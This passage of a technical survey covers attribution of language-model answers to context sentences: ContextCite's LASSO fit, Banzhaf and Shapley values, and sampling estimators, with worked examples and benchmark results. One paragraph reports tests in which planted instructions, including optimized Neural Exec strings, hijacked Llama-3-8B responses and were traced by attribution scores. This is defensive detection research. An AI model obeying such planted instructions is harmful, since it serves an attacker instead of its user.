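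The sparsity argument is much stronger for the second dataset. With k = 6 and d = 103, k log d is about 28, far below the 104 runs least squares needs. For the news articles, with k = 11 and d = 32, k log d is about 38, more than the 33 runs least squares needs, so a news summary sentence near the top of that range gains little from sparsity. These values of k may also be too low, since removing one sentence at a time can miss a fact that appears twice in the context.

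In the same experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted LASSO and ordinary least squares to between 32 and 512 ablations and measured the prediction error on ablations that neither fit had used. LASSO needed fewer ablations to give an accurate surrogate on both datasets. This is expected at the smallest budgets. With 32 ablations and 103 sentences, infinitely many sets of coefficients match every ablation perfectly, and least squares does not favour a sparse one. Even a very small LASSO penalty favours coefficients whose absolute values have a small sum, which tends to concentrate the weight on a few sentences.

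Their illustration uses 32 ablations of a 98-sentence article on the climate of Antarctica. Asked about the weather there in January, Llama-3-8B answered that temperatures at McMurdo Station range from −26°C to −3°C and that temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula are around 15°C. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report these coefficients:

| Source | Score |
|---|---|
| Sentence on temperatures along the Antarctic Peninsula | 58.1 |
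| Sentence on monthly means at McMurdo Station | 33.9 |
| Sentence on how dry the continent is | 3.06 |
| The heading "Ice shelves" | −1.71 |

The measured logits fall into four clusters, depending on which of the top two sentences an ablation keeps. Removing both sentences lowers the logit by about as much as the two separate removals combined, so a linear model fits well.

The model misread both sentences. According to the article, −26°C is the August mean at McMurdo, and 15°C is a record on a peninsula where summer temperatures are mostly below freezing. The high scores identify the sentences that led to the answer, even though neither supports it.

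### What the coefficients estimate

If there is no penalty and we know v for all 2^d subsets, the coefficients of the equally weighted least-squares linear fit are the Banzhaf values. This result goes back to Hammer and Holzman (1992). *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) credits them only with the case where v is always 0 or 1 and never falls when a source is added, and presents a proof for general v. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) had already proved the general case by checking that the derivatives of the squared error are zero at the Banzhaf values.

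A shorter argument also works for any v. Across all subsets, the presence of one source is uncorrelated with the presence of any other, so each regression coefficient is the same as if its source were the only input. The coefficient of source i is therefore the average of v over subsets that contain i, minus the average over subsets that don't. Pairing each subset S that lacks i with S ∪ {i} shows that this difference is the average marginal contribution of i over all 2^(d−1) subsets of the other sources, which is the Banzhaf value.

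*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) treats this regression and Kernel SHAP's as two ways to approximate v by a sum of separate effects. The equal-weight fit does not constrain the total, so Banzhaf values need not add up to v(D) − v(∅).

A group of m sources that raises v by h when all m are present, and has no effect otherwise, shows how much the two can differ.

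- Under Shapley, a source gets credit only in the orders in which it is the last of the group to enter. This happens in 1/m of the orders, so its share is h/m.
- Under Banzhaf, a source gets credit only for the subsets that contain the other m − 1 members. These are 1/2^(m−1) of all subsets, so its share is h/2^(m−1).

We can write any v as a constant plus a sum of such terms, one for each group of sources, where h can be positive or negative. Both values are linear, so the shares apply to each term separately.

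| Sources in the interaction | Shapley share of each | Banzhaf share of each | Total credit under Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 50% |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 19% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 2% |

If no interaction involves more than two sources, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical for every source. When larger groups interact, the two values usually differ. For example, if an answer needs ten sentences together, each sentence has a Banzhaf value close to zero, because a random half of the context rarely contains all ten.

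If each source is kept independently with probability p instead of ½, the fit estimates a weighted Banzhaf value, and each member's share in a group of m becomes p^(m−1). *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) derives this general result, which includes Hammer and Holzman's as the case p = ½. As p approaches 1, the share approaches 1 for groups of every size. In the limit, the fit gives leave-one-out scores, where each member gets the group's whole effect because removing any one member eliminates it.

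### Fitting the three-source game

In the game with A, B and C, the only interaction is the overlap between A and B, so the Banzhaf values should match the Shapley values. They do. The average of v is −5.5 over the four subsets with A and −9 over the four without it, which gives A a coefficient of 3.5. For B the averages are −6.5 and −8, which gives 1.5, and C gets 0. (The values of v are log-probabilities, but in this range they differ from logits by less than 0.01.)

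The equal-weight fit has the same coefficients as Kernel SHAP, but its intercept is −9.75 instead of −10. Its predictions are off by 0.25 on all eight subsets. Kernel SHAP's predictions are off by 0.5 on four subsets and exact on the other four, so its total squared error is twice as large.

Now add the penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the LASSO in scikit-learn, a Python library. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso*, the fit minimizes

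(1/2n) × (sum of squared errors) + α × (sum of absolute coefficients)

where α is the penalty. When the fit uses every subset once, each column of zeros and ones has a variance of ¼ and is uncorrelated with the others. Moving a coefficient by t from its least-squares value then adds t²/8 to the first term, while every unit of shrinkage saves α in the second. The best compromise is to shrink each coefficient by 4α, or to set it to zero if it is smaller than that.

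| Penalty α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.46 | 1.46 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

ContextCite sets α to 0.01, so the shrinkage is only 0.04, which is negligible compared with a score of 58.1. In a sample of ablations, the columns are correlated by chance, so the shrinkage is not exactly 4α for every source.

Two programs with the same nominal penalty can give different scores, because the shrinkage also depends on how the software scales its inputs. If a program first rescales every column to a variance of 1, the same penalty shrinks each coefficient by 0.02 instead of 0.04. If it also divides the logits by the number of tokens in the statement before the fit, and multiplies the coefficients back afterwards, the shrinkage is 0.02 per token. For a statement of 20 tokens, that is 0.4, enough to reduce a weak source's score to zero.

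Sometimes even the highest-scoring source has a low score. In one of the random examples from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B names the party of Sir Robert Askin, an Australian politician, and the two highest scores in the Wikipedia article are 0.039 and 0.013. The third is zero. The model may have known the answer, or the article may supply it in so many places that no single sentence matters. By contrast, the top score for a sentence in a news summary was 34.3. Part of that gap reflects length, since a long statement full of names and figures has more log-probability to lose than a short answer. This makes scores hard to compare between statements.

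### The 2024 evaluation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: CNN DailyMail, TyDi QA, and Hotpot QA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The responses came from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, both small models of that year. For every sentence of a response, they computed scores from 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations and measured the top-k log-probability drop for k = 1, 3 and 5, as well as the LDS. They compared ContextCite with four other ways to score a source:

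- the attention that the response tokens pay to it, averaged over all attention heads and layers of the model;
- the size of the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the source's tokens;
- the similarity between the source and the statement according to a separate sentence-embedding model;
- the leave-one-out score.

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four baselines on both measures, and more ablations could improve its results. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. No method can beat exact leave-one-out scores on the top-1 drop, so ContextCite can only have beaten them on larger values of k and on the LDS. On long Wikipedia articles, it did so with a fraction of the computation.

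The result held when Cohen-Wang and colleagues added Mistral-7B, the MS MARCO dataset of search questions, and more attention and gradient methods, and in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B. These tests did not include a Shapley estimator that samples random orders, so they don't show whether a fitted model beats sampling. In an appendix, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their fit with Kernel SHAP and found that their fit picked more influential sources.

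Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on planted instructions, where the experimenter knows which sentence caused the response. One attack, Neural Exec, hides an instruction inside a string of optimized text. It succeeded against Llama-3-8B in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of those. On Phi-3-mini, ContextCite ranked the planted text first for 90% of handwritten instructions and 85% of optimized ones, with only about 20 examples of each. In one miss, the instruction was to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a pool player. It changed only a detail of the response, and the planted sentence still ranked among the top three.

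The scores can also modestly improve answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer each question, computed scores with 256 ablations, and asked again with only the highest-scoring material as context. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose by at most 3.1% on Hotpot QA and 1.3% on Natural Questions. Keeping too little context lowered F1, which fell by 1.3% on Hotpot QA when they selected by the single best sentence.

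### Later uses of the same fit

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses almost the same procedure to score single tokens, with the logit as the target and the same penalty of 0.01. Like ContextCite, it uses LASSO because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given sequence, so the fit can use fewer ablations than there are sources. This reasoning is weaker when the sources are small. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a lower LDS with words as sources, and suggest that a statement may depend on many words.

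*AttriBoT* (2024) uses ContextCite as a baseline for a different task, approximating leave-one-out scores quickly, and reports that its own methods offer a better trade-off between compute and accuracy. It describes ContextCite's surrogate as an approximation to leave-one-out scores. When each source is included with probability 1/2, this is true only if sources don't interact. In the three-source game, A has a leave-one-out score of 3, but the fit gives 3.5 before the penalty, even with all eight subsets. Some of ContextCite's error in such a comparison therefore comes from estimating a different quantity, and more runs would not remove it.

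## How sampling-based Shapley estimators work

Sampling-based Shapley estimators measure a random sample of a source's marginal contributions and use the mean as its score. Kernel SHAP and ContextCite instead get their scores from a fitted model.

### One marginal contribution at a time

The simplest estimator scores a single source i:

1. Put all d sources in a random order, and let S be the set of sources that come before i.
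2. Run the model on the context that keeps S, then on the context that keeps S and i, and record v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).
3. Repeat with new random orders and average the results.

The order only decides which sources the context keeps. Whatever it keeps stays in its original position in the text.

Because every order is equally likely, each measurement equals the Shapley value on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of repetitions, though it can be far off when there are few. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) gives its variance as the variance of one marginal contribution divided by the number of repetitions, so halving the typical error takes four times as many repetitions.

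In the game with A, B and C, adding A raises v by 4 in half of the orders and by 3 in the other half, so one measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of 25 measurements has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each measurement takes two model runs and helps estimate the score of only one source, so measuring ten sources five times each takes 100 runs.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling, which Castro, Gómez and Tejada published in 2009, measures every source's marginal contribution in each random order it draws. It starts with the empty context, adds the sources one by one in that order, and runs the model after each addition. Each run between the empty and full contexts gives the value of v both after one source is added and before the next one is.

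*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) counts md + 1 runs for m orders. Every order ends with the full context, so storing that result reduces the count to m(d − 1) + 2. Different orders can also share other subsets, so *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) recommends storing every value. This helps most when there are few sources. Ten random orders of ten sources start with 6.5 different sources on average, so about a third of the one-source runs are repeats, whereas repeats are rare with 100 sources.

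The scores remain unbiased because each source is equally likely to enter at any point in the order. After every pass, they add up to exactly v(D) − v(∅), because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

With n runs, permutation sampling can make about n/d passes over the d sources, so the variance of a score is about d/n times the variance of one marginal contribution. Measuring the sources separately doubles that factor to 2d/n. With either method, the number of runs needed for a given variance grows in proportion to the number of sources.

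*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a number of orders that is always enough. If r is the gap between a source's largest and smallest marginal contribution, its score is within ε of the Shapley value with probability at least 1 − δ after

m ≥ r² log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

orders. For an error of at most a tenth of r, with 95% confidence, this comes to 185 orders. With ten sources that is 1,667 runs before any reuse, more than the 1,024 that exact Shapley values require. With 100 sources it is over 18,000. The formula allows for the worst case, and A in the three-source game would need only about 100 orders for the same accuracy. A source that always makes the same marginal contribution needs one.

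### Reversed orders

In the three-source game, a pass in the order A, B, C gives scores of 4, 1 and 0, and a pass in the reverse order gives 3, 2 and 0.

| Order | Contexts run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none, A, AB, ABC | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | none, C, BC, ABC | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | six distinct contexts | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The averages are the exact Shapley values because reversing the order splits the overlap between A and B equally. The same happens with any two sources, so if no interaction involves more than two, one order and its reverse give exact Shapley values for d sources in 2d runs.

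Statisticians call such a pair antithetic. *Antithetic and Monte Carlo kernel estimators for partial rankings* (2018) defines the antithetic partner of an order as the one farthest from it. If distance is the number of pairs of items ranked differently in the two orders, the partner of a complete order is its reverse.

The sources that come before i in one order come after it in the other, so the reversed pass runs the complement of every context in the original pass. Kernel SHAP's paired sampling also runs complements, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps. They split v into two parts:

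- the odd part, [v(S) − v(D \ S)] / 2, which changes sign when S and its complement trade places;
- the even part, [v(S) + v(D \ S)] / 2, which stays the same.

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Averaging an order with its reverse cancels the even part exactly, which removes all the noise it would have added.

Noise from the odd part remains, and in some games it is the only noise. Suppose v rises by 6 once any two of three sources are present, so each source has a Shapley value of 2. The order A, B, C and its reverse both give all 6 to B, because B enters second in each. The second pass therefore adds no information, whereas a fresh random order would have had a two-in-three chance of putting another source in the middle.

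A user can also choose orders that are spread out more evenly than random ones. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) studies kernel herding, which picks each new order to complement those already used. Under certain conditions, the error after m orders shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. Choosing the orders takes extra computation but no extra model runs. The faster rate matters most when the user can run many orders, which is seldom possible for a long context.

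### Stopping a pass early

Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley needs fewer runs because it can end passes early. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) developed it in *What is your data worth?* to score training examples, where each evaluation of v means training a model on part of the data. Before adding each source, the method compares the latest value with v(D). Once the difference is smaller than a chosen tolerance, the pass ends and all remaining sources get a marginal contribution of zero for that order.

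Ghorbani and Zou justify this by noting that each additional example matters less as the training set grows, and that a model's measured performance is uncertain anyway because the test set is finite. They set the tolerance according to that uncertainty, and report much less computation without significant bias.

Neither fact carries over well to a context. The last sentence to enter may be the one that contains the answer, and v has no comparable measurement noise, because the same context and stored response give the same probability each time, apart from rounding. The saving depends on how the response uses its sources. With 100 sources, an average pass stops after about:

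- 50 runs, if only one source matters;
- 84 runs, if five sources matter and each makes its own contribution;
- 17 runs, if five sources matter but any one of them is enough.

With truncation, the user also has to wait for each result before deciding whether to do the next run. In ordinary permutation sampling, the whole order is known in advance, so all its contexts can run in parallel.

The zeros introduce a bias that sampling more orders doesn't remove. With a tolerance of 1.5 in the three-source game, the pass stops once A is present, because v is then −6, which is within 1.5 of the full context's −5. B then gets zero in the three orders in which it follows A, so its average over all six orders is 1 instead of 1.5.

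The contributions missed in one pass always add up to less than the tolerance, but individual contributions can be much larger if they have opposite signs. Suppose one document raises the log-probability of the response by 4 and another, which contradicts it, lowers it by 4. The empty and full contexts then have the same value, so every pass stops before adding any sources. Both documents get a score of zero, although their Shapley values are 4 and −4.

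### Beta Shapley

Truncated estimators still approximate the Shapley value, but in *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2021) estimate a different quantity. They drop the efficiency axiom, on the grounds that a user who wants to rank training examples doesn't need the scores to add up to a particular total. The other three axioms allow a family of averages called semivalues, which differ in how they weight marginal contributions by the size of the set that the source joins. The Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores are all semivalues.

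To see what Beta Shapley measures, draw a number p between 0 and 1, keep each of the other sources with probability p, and measure the marginal contribution of i. If p is always ½, the average is the Banzhaf value. If all values of p are equally likely, it is the Shapley value. Beta(α, β)-Shapley draws p with a density proportional to

p^(β−1) × (1 − p)^(α−1)

so Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value, a large α favours small sets, and a large β favours large ones. As β grows with α fixed at 1, the result approaches the leave-one-out score. The three-source game shows the effect:

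| | Weight on sets of 0, 1 and 2 others | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 67%, 27%, 7% | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Beta(1, 1), the Shapley value | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 7%, 27%, 67% | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0%, 0%, 100% | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Permutation passes can estimate all of these. The user multiplies each marginal contribution by the ratio of its position's weight to the equal weight that Shapley gives every position, then averages as before. For Beta(4, 1) with three sources, the multipliers are 2, 0.8 and 0.2. The estimate is unbiased for the Beta value, but unless both parameters are 1, more runs need not bring it closer to the Shapley value. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) also distinguishes values designed to improve rankings from methods that approximate the Shapley value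 itself, a distinction that matters when the scores determine a payment.

Kwon and Zou favour small sets because of their experiments with training data. They flipped the labels of 10% of the examples in datasets of 200 and compared the marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled examples. The two groups differed clearly when the examples joined small sets, but were indistinguishable when the sets had more than about 150 members. Larger sets matter more when an answer combines several passages. If a response needs three sources together, the Shapley value gives each source 1/3 of the joint effect, but Beta(4, 1) gives each only 1/15, because a small random set seldom contains the other two.

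### Using each run for several sources

In permutation sampling, a run contributes to the scores of at most two sources, the one that has just entered and the one that enters next. But the result also contains information about every other source, since each is either present or absent. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) introduced the principle of maximum sample reuse, which uses every run to update every score. For Banzhaf values, it uses the same kind of random ablations as ContextCite. It scores each source by the average of v over the runs that kept it minus the average over the runs that didn't, whereas ContextCite fits a model.

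Wang and Jia argue that, among the semivalues in use, only the Banzhaf value allows an efficient estimator of this kind. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, give a version that is unbiased for Shapley values too. If q(S) is the probability of drawing S, each run adds v(S)/q(S) to the score of source i, multiplied by

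1 / [d × C(d − 1, s − 1)] if S contains i, and −1 / [d × C(d − 1, s)] if it doesn't

where s is the size of S. The score is the average of these terms over all runs.

This estimator is unbiased but can still be inaccurate. Witter and colleagues point out that its variance depends on the squared values of v, while the variance of a sampled marginal contribution depends on squared differences between neighbouring values, which are usually much smaller. The problem is worse for long responses, whose log-probability might be near −60 whatever the context. That constant doesn't affect the true Shapley values, but it adds a lot of noise to the estimates unless the user subtracts v(∅) first.

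SVARM, which Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, avoids this particular trouble by keeping two separate averages for each source. One estimates the average of v(S ∪ {i}) and the other the average of v(S), with S drawn as the Shapley value requires. Their difference is the score, so a constant cancels out. The method alternates between two kinds of draw:

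- It picks a size s with probability proportional to 1/s, runs the model on a random subset of that size, and updates the first average of every source in the subset.
- It picks a size s with probability proportional to 1/(d − s), runs the model again, and updates the second average of every source left out.

These probabilities make both averages correct for all sources at once. On average, a run updates about 3 sources when there are 10, and about 19 when there are 100. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the variance is at most of order log d / (n − d), while the bound for permutation sampling is of order d/n.

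The bounds treat the variances as constants, but the variances differ between the two methods. For example, source C in the three-source game never changes v, so permutation sampling gives it exactly zero after one pass. SVARM might compare the context AC, where v is −6, with the context B, where v is −8, and credit C with the difference of 2. That difference comes from A and B, and only averaging over more runs removes it from C's estimate.

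Fumagalli and colleagues compared the three estimators on eight value functions, with about 100 runs per source. The mean squared errors on four of them were:

| Value function | Sources | Sample reuse | SVARM | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 14 | 0.00075 | 0.00037 | 0.00062 |
| Cancer | 30 | 0.022 | 0.0035 | 0.00011 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.0035 |
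| Crime | 101 | 36 | 15 | 2.7 |

SVARM beat permutation sampling on DistilBERT and an image model but lost on the other six problems, by a factor of about 30 on Cancer. Its better bound did not help on the problems with the most sources, even though its advantage in the bound is largest there.

### Stratifying by size

Much of the variation in v comes from the number of sources present, since a context with 90 of 100 sentences usually makes the response more probable than one with ten. Stratified estimators remove this variation by averaging within each size. Maleki and colleagues did so for marginal contributions in 2013. Kolpaczki and colleagues do it for the values themselves, using the identity

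φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ over s from 0 to d − 1 of [ average v of the sets of size s + 1 that contain i − average v of the sets of size s that don't ]

For A in the three-source game, the differences are 4, 3.5 and 3, and their mean is 3.5. In Stratified SVARM, every run updates one of the averages used to compute such differences for each source. The method runs all subsets of size 1 and d − 1 and the full context, then measures each remaining average at least once before drawing further subsets at random.

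On synthetic games it was much more accurate than permutation sampling. On three machine-learning models with 14 features each, a variant that never draws the same subset twice was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP and more accurate than the other methods. The drawback is the number of runs it needs to start up, which is 62 for ten sources and 1,142 for 100. These counts include the empty context, which Kolpaczki and colleagues assume needs no run.

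### What a budget buys

| Method | Runs | Target | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single marginal contributions | 2 per measurement of one source | Shapley | none |
| Permutation sampling | d − 1 per order, plus 2 | Shapley | none |
| Reversed pairs | 2(d − 1) per pair, plus 2 | Shapley | none |
| Truncated Monte Carlo | at most d − 1 per order, plus 2 | Shapley | late sources get zeros |
| Beta Shapley | as for permutation sampling | Beta(α, β) value | none for its own target |
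| SVARM | 1 per draw, at least 2d + 3 in total | Shapley | none |
| Stratified SVARM | 1 per draw, after the start-up runs | Shapley | none |
| Sample reuse, each source kept with probability ½ | 1 per draw | Banzhaf | none |

The "plus 2" covers the empty and full contexts, which a user runs only once. If no subsets repeat by chance, budgets of 32 and 100 runs buy the following:

| Method | d = 10, 32 runs | d = 10, 100 runs | d = 100, 32 runs | d = 100, 100 runs |
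|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single marginal contributions | 1 or 2 per source | 5 per source | 1 each for 16 sources | 1 each for 50 sources |
| Permutation sampling | 3 orders | 10 orders | no full order | no full order |
| Reversed pairs | 1 pair | 5 pairs | no pair | no pair |
| SVARM | start-up and 10 draws | start-up and 78 draws | start-up incomplete | start-up incomplete |
| Stratified SVARM | start-up incomplete | start-up and 38 draws | start-up incomplete | start-up incomplete |
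| Sample reuse for Banzhaf values | 32 draws | 100 draws | 32 draws | 100 draws |

With ten sources, permutation sampling gives usable but noisy scores. Averaging over three orders reduces a score's standard deviation to 58% of that of a single marginal contribution, and averaging over ten reduces it to 32%. With 100 sources, a full order takes 101 runs, so even the larger budget of 100 runs is too small to complete one.

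If sampling stops after 32 runs, only 31 of the 100 sources have been added to the context, and the other 69 have no score. Each of the 31 joined at most 30 others, so the measured contributions all come from small contexts, and their average is a biased estimate of the Shapley value. Drawing a separate random set for each source avoids this bias but leaves 84 sources without a score after 32 runs.

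Sample reuse for Banzhaf values scores all 100 sources from 32 runs. Each score is the difference between two averages of v, each over about 16 runs, so the score of a source with no effect still has a standard deviation about 0.35 times that of v.

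## Why a fitted model can need fewer model runs

With ten sources and 32 runs, permutation sampling measures each source's marginal contribution three times, while a regression uses all 32 runs to estimate every coefficient. This reuse alone gains little, because a marginal contribution is a much more precise measurement than a single run. The regression's main advantage is that its error depends on the part of v that a linear model misses, rather than on the size of v. When only a few sources matter, LASSO can even score every source with fewer runs than one permutation pass takes.

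### The additivity axiom

Nematov and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that linear models satisfy the additivity axiom. They use this to explain why, in their tests on retrieved documents, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite often found the most influential documents about as well as exact Shapley values did.

That axiom only requires the scores for a sum of two value functions to equal the sums of their separate scores. Exact Shapley values satisfy it for any v. Permutation sampling also satisfies it if it uses the same random orders for every value function, and Kernel SHAP does if it uses the same sample of contexts. Since both kinds of method can satisfy the axiom, it can't explain why one does better.

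ContextCite breaks the axiom because of its penalty. In the game with A, B and C, a penalty of 0.4 shrinks every coefficient by 1.6, so B's coefficient of 1.5 becomes 0. Adding the game to itself doubles B's coefficient to 3, which the penalty reduces to 1.4, but the axiom requires it to be 0 + 0 = 0.

Nematov and colleagues confuse the axiom with additivity of v itself. A linear surrogate is additive in that sense by construction, even if its coefficients are wrong. Accuracy improves when v is close to additive, because a linear surrogate can then fit it closely. But if v is exactly additive, regression has no advantage over permutation sampling. Each source's marginal contribution is then the same whichever other sources are present, so one permutation pass of d + 1 runs gives exact values, as does a regression on the same d + 1 contexts.

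### The same runs with and without a fit

Covert and Lee compared two versions of Kernel SHAP that both use every run for every score. The original version fits a regression to the sampled contexts, using a matrix A that records how often those contexts keep each pair of sources. The unbiased version replaces these frequencies with their long-run averages, which can be calculated from the sampling probabilities without running the model. With three sources, the averages are 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 elsewhere.

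The four contexts from the earlier example, {A}, {B, C}, {B} and {A, C}, show what this replacement does:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Original Kernel SHAP | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Unbiased Kernel SHAP | 3.17 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

Every context in this sample that keeps source C also keeps A or B, so v is fairly high in those contexts. The regression adjusts for the presence of A and B and gives C a score of zero. The unbiased version uses the rate at which C would appear with the other sources in the long run, rather than the rate in this sample, and so credits C with some of their effect.

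When v is additive, the vector b equals the sampled matrix times the true scores, so multiplying b by the inverse of the sampled matrix recovers the scores exactly. The inverse of the long-run matrix doesn't undo that multiplication, so it leaves an error that grows with the size of the effects, even though a linear model fits v perfectly.

Covert and Lee first estimated the scores for one prediction about a person's income 250 times with each version and split the error into bias and variance. Variance made up nearly all of the error in both versions. The original had almost no bias and much lower variance. They then ran each version 100 times on 100 predictions from each of four tabular datasets and counted the samples needed to reach the same mean squared error. Dividing the unbiased version's count by the original's gives:

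| Dataset | Without pairing | With complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 30 | 129 |
| Bank marketing | 24 | 91 |
| German credit | 1,269 | 422 |
| Breast cancer genes | 36 | 40 |

Both versions reuse their runs fully, so reuse can't explain these ratios. Fumagalli and colleagues treat unbiased Kernel SHAP as equivalent to the sample-reuse estimator for Shapley values. In their benchmark, that estimator had a larger error than permutation sampling on seven of eight value functions and the same error on the eighth, even though permutation sampling uses each run for at most two sources.

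### An approximate variance calculation

To estimate roughly how much reuse and fitting each contribute, suppose a user samples contexts uniformly and n is well above d. v is the sum of its best linear fit and a residual with variance σ². Suppose also that the residual consists entirely of interactions of order k.

The regression is the easier case. Each column of zeros and ones has a variance of 1/4, and the residual acts as noise, so by the standard formula each score has a variance of about

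σ² / (n × 1/4) = 4σ²/n

For permutation sampling, write each interaction as a term that equals +c when an even number of its k members are present and −c when an odd number are. Written this way, different interactions are uncorrelated across random contexts, and each contributes c² to σ². Adding a member flips the sign and changes v by 2c in one direction or the other, which contributes 4c² to the variance of that member's marginal contribution. Adding any other source leaves the term unchanged. Since each interaction affects k sources, the variances of one marginal contribution add up to 4kσ² over all sources, or 4kσ²/d on average. With n/d passes, the average variance of a score is about

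(4kσ²/d) / (n/d) = 4kσ²/n

The regression has d times as many measurements per score, but each is about d/k times as noisy. This leaves the regression with an advantage of about a factor of k, regardless of the number of sources. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that about half of the other sources are present when a source is added. Permutation passes also add sources to much smaller and larger contexts, where interactions can have a different effect.

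In the three-source game, the only interaction is the overlap between A and B. It has order 2 and leaves the best linear fit off by 0.25 everywhere, so σ² is 0.0625. For a large number of runs, the variances, multiplied by n, are:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample reuse without a fit | 2.5 | 12.5 | 14.75 | 9.9 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Regression | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

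The permutation figures count three runs per order, and storing the result for the full context would reduce them by a third. Sample reuse without a fit does worst for C, whose score picks up noise from the effects of A and B. Permutation sampling gets C exactly right, and all of its error is in the scores for A and B, which interact. The regression has a smaller total error but spreads it evenly across the sources, so a source with no effect still gets a noisy score.

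The regression loses some of its lead when n is close to d, because it has to separate d coefficients with few runs to spare. Its variance is then closer to 4σ²/(n − d), which reduces the lead from k to about k(1 − d/n). On this estimate, permutation sampling's average variance is the following multiple of the regression's:

| Order of the interactions | d = 10, n = 32 | d = 10, n = 100 | d = 32, n = 64 | d = 32, n = 100 |
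|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

With 32 sentences, 64 runs and only pairwise interactions, the regression has no lead at all.

### Sampling only the residual

If the error depends on what the model misses, a better model should reduce it. But a flexible model's own Shapley values may differ from those of v, however many runs go into fitting it. Witter and colleagues correct for this with regression-adjusted Monte Carlo, which uses the linearity of Shapley values. For any model f,

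φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(v − f)

The method works as follows:

1. Run the language model on a sample of ablated contexts and fit f to the results.
2. Calculate the Shapley values of f exactly, which is fast for linear models and decision trees.
3. Estimate the Shapley values of the residual v − f by sample reuse.
4. Add the two.

Sample reuse is noisy when it averages large values, but here it averages only residuals. In the three-source game, the residuals from the best linear fit have a variance of 0.0625, compared with 3.69 for v.

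The fitted model f tends to match its training runs too closely, so residuals from those runs are misleadingly small. Witter and colleagues therefore split the runs into ten parts, fit f to nine of them and measure the residuals on the tenth. They repeat this for each part and average the results. This makes the estimate unbiased. If they instead use all the runs both to fit f and to measure the residuals, and f is a linear model with the Shapley weights, the correction is exactly zero and the method reduces to Leverage SHAP.

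They tested the method on eight tabular datasets with 40 runs per feature. The models under explanation were neural networks for datasets with fewer than 30 features and random forests for the rest. The mean squared errors, relative to the squared size of the true Shapley values, include:

| Method | Adult | Breast Cancer | Communities | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | 0.0043 | 0.0011 | 0.00010 | 0.0015 |
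| Kernel SHAP | 0.0016 | 0.0023 | 0.000092 | 0.00088 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00054 | 0.00097 | 0.000065 | 0.00046 |
| Adjusted, linear f | 0.00083 | 0.0010 | 0.000059 | 0.00054 |
| Adjusted, tree-based f | 0.000017 | 0.00031 | 0.000026 | 0.00014 |

With trees as the fitted model, the average error is 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's and 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's. Trees have an obvious advantage on the larger datasets, where the model being explained is itself a set of trees, but they also do far better on Adult, where that model is a neural network. As Witter and colleagues increased the number of runs, the linear model's prediction error levelled off, while the trees' kept falling.

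Kernel SHAP's lead over permutation sampling is less consistent. Its average error is about 40% lower, but twice as high on Breast Cancer. Permutation SHAP has a lower median error than both Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP on Breast Cancer, NHANES and Communities. A linear fit therefore doesn't guarantee lower error, even at 40 runs per feature.

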